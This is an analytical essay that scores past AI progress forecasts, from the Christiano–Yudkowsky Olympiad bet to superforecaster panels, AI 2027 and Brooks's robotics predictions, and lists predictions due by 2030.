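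Yudkowsky's figure made a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano's did. By Bayes' rule, the result should therefore double the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide:

odds after = odds before × 16/8

Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would now give Yudkowsky a two-in-three chance of being the better guide, and someone who had given him a 30 per cent chance would now give him 46 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved in Christiano's favour by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

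Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, roughly doubling the odds of each.

Doubling the odds is probably too much for an outsider. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the result tested their quick guesses more than their theories of AI. One commenter suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead, and Christiano agreed that doubling them was unreasonable as a general rule. He also pointed out that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extend, while his theory is about crowded and valuable fields.

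The prediction market came closer than either man. Soon after it opened in 2022, one trader reported pushing its probability down from 58 to 40 per cent, which was still well above Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Does AI's revenue favour a gradual takeoff?

Christiano has also argued that rising revenue from AI is evidence for his view. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, the explosion could begin when they earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six powers of ten. Suppose each power of ten is equally likely. Every time revenue passes another one without an explosion, the fast view loses a sixth of its original probability. Once revenue reaches R,

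shift in the odds towards slow takeoff = 1 / (1 − log₁₀(R / $10 million) / 6)

Revenue of $1 billion, Christiano's guess for 2023, shifts the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5, and revenue of $100 billion shifts them by a factor of 3. If the press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion, which gives a factor of 3.2. Someone who began with even odds would now give slow takeoff a probability of 76 per cent. On these assumptions, revenue is stronger evidence for Christiano than the Olympiad was for Yudkowsky.

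A critic who expects a fast takeoff objected that his view implies no such range, because it concerns a kind of AI that does not exist yet and so implies nothing about what today's software will earn. He added that nobody had doubted AI would earn a billion dollars, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year. Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must also expect earlier AI not to transform the economy first, so some level of revenue must count against that view.

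Christiano's answer is fair, but AI is still far from that level, with revenue of $135 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of world output. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so takeoff has not begun by Christiano's 2018 test. If extremely powerful AI arrives soon, while the economy is still growing at about 3 per cent a year, the takeoff will count as fast by that test.

Christiano himself now thinks this could happen. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon, with AI possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months. He also called for a pause in development.

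### Panels of experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about world politics). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
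|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts doubted an Olympiad gold about as much as Christiano did, and the superforecasters doubted it much more. The four results together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which included questions on weapons and energy.

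The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The panel's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it was no better than extending the trend. Reviews of older technology forecasts usually did not compare them with simple rules like these.

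Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a newer panel how long the best time horizon would be by the end of the year, measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

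Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, but the horizon had recently been doubling every four to five months. At that rate, it would have reached about 5 or 6 hours by December.

The median expert expected AI to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Even at the seven-month doubling rate, progress from Mythos Preview's level would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the panel's dates imply a sharp slowdown.

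Superforecasters and experts have both raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a scale that puts electricity at level 8, superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A different group did better on tests of AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

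| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
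| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were roughly right about most of the tests, so not everyone underestimated AI's abilities. Their largest mistakes were about AI's effects, some of which they overestimated and others they underestimated. The survey included an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of why their revenue forecast was too low. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

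People who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so one year's results are a poor guide to whose long-range view is right.

*AI 2027* made more specific predictions, which its own authors later graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of each change with the speed the scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, rather than the predicted two, so it grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

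That figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged whole categories, such as revenue and computing power. The mean of the individual predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84, partly because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. Grading the separate predictions also required judgement. For mid-2025, they used a best SWE-bench Verified score of 74.5 per cent, against a forecast of 85. *Checking in on AI-2027* counts the forecast as nearly correct because a model scored 82 per cent in September, using a set-up that let it make several attempts at each problem.

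The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress by summer 2026 at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with 75 per cent as the main figure. At that pace, an "automated coder" would be expected in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for this milestone later during 2025, then brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

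*AI 2027* was less accurate about who would be building AI. It put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the authors found a lead of at most two months among the top American companies. It also predicted that the Chinese government would combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that this happened.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, also expected AI development to be more concentrated than it has been so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade.

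Company leaders also expected slightly too much progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public expected much too little, and experts somewhat too little. He estimates that what company leaders expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

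AI Forecast Ledger is much harsher, rating only one of its five settled forecasts correct. But it selects the most prominent claims and counts forecasts that come true late as misses. For example, it lists as missed the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by the end of 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic said AI was writing 80 per cent of the company's own code. The missed deadline would matter to a company planning for next year, but Todd's method is more useful for judging whether to expect the change at all.

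### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has one of the longest public records of any gradualist. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up "pretty well", though he was "a little too optimistic".

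By mid-2026 he had graded all his predictions dated before 2030, seven of them before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Another was that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent.

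In many of his predictions, Brooks claims only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These are easier to get right, because they come true even if the thing never happens. He did worse with some of his predictions that something would happen by a certain year. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offered them have paused them.

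Brooks also decides what meets the terms of his predictions. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to offer this already, but Brooks doesn't accept its cars as fully driverless, because remote staff can tell them what to do when the right action is unclear.

His successful predictions are mostly about machines that have to work in the physical world. He did predict that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he says large language models fit that prediction. But he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and they are a form of deep learning. His record is therefore good evidence of slow progress in robots and vehicles but little evidence about language models.

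### New results since October 2026

METR's study of Anthropic also tested some forecasts. Infobae reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index of test results. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

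*AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up research on AI software 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's figure is close to this, but it covers all progress, including progress from more computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

OpenAI's figures on its own research work suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. METR's estimate and OpenAI's figures could both be correct, because METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks and everyday research is messier.

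Both camps may prove wrong about the time horizon. The AI Futures Project calculated that, at the pace of *AI 2027*, the 80 per cent horizon would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If the horizon has doubled every four months since May, it will be about 12 hours by then. That would be about 3.5 times the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and a tenth of the scenario's figure. METR may not be able to measure the horizon precisely enough to confirm this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

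Revenue is an exception to the pattern of panels forecasting too little progress and scenarios too much. *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company in 2026, and press reports put both OpenAI and Anthropic above that.

### Predictions that fall due by 2030

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel prize-winners in most fields |
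| Mid-2027 | AI Futures Project | Automated coder, if progress continues at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027* |
| During 2027 | Aschenbrenner | Human-level AI |
| Late 2027 | Christiano | Very rapid progress before then, with a possible AI takeover |
| 2027 or 2028 | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI may outscore experts on most existing tests, with slow economic effects |
| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo | Even chance of an automated coder (forecast of early 2026) |
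| 2028 | Superforecasters in the 2026 panel | Even chance of 80% success on eight-hour software tasks (experts: 2030) |
| 2029 | Kurzweil | Machines match human intelligence |
| January 2030 | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | 60% chance of an automated coder |
| 2030 | Forecasters in the 2022 tournament | Nick Bostrom says human-level AI exists (experts 9%, superforecasters 1%) |
| 2030 | Brooks | No earlier than this: widely available dexterous robot hands, and an expensive robot that can get around almost any American home |

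Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the first of these, Anthropic's prediction, about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

Several other forecasts will be hard to grade. The AI Futures Project now assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not count against its forecast if governments or companies had paused development. The tournament question depends on one philosopher's opinion. The forecasts for eight-hour tasks are the easiest to check, as long as METR can still measure the time horizon.
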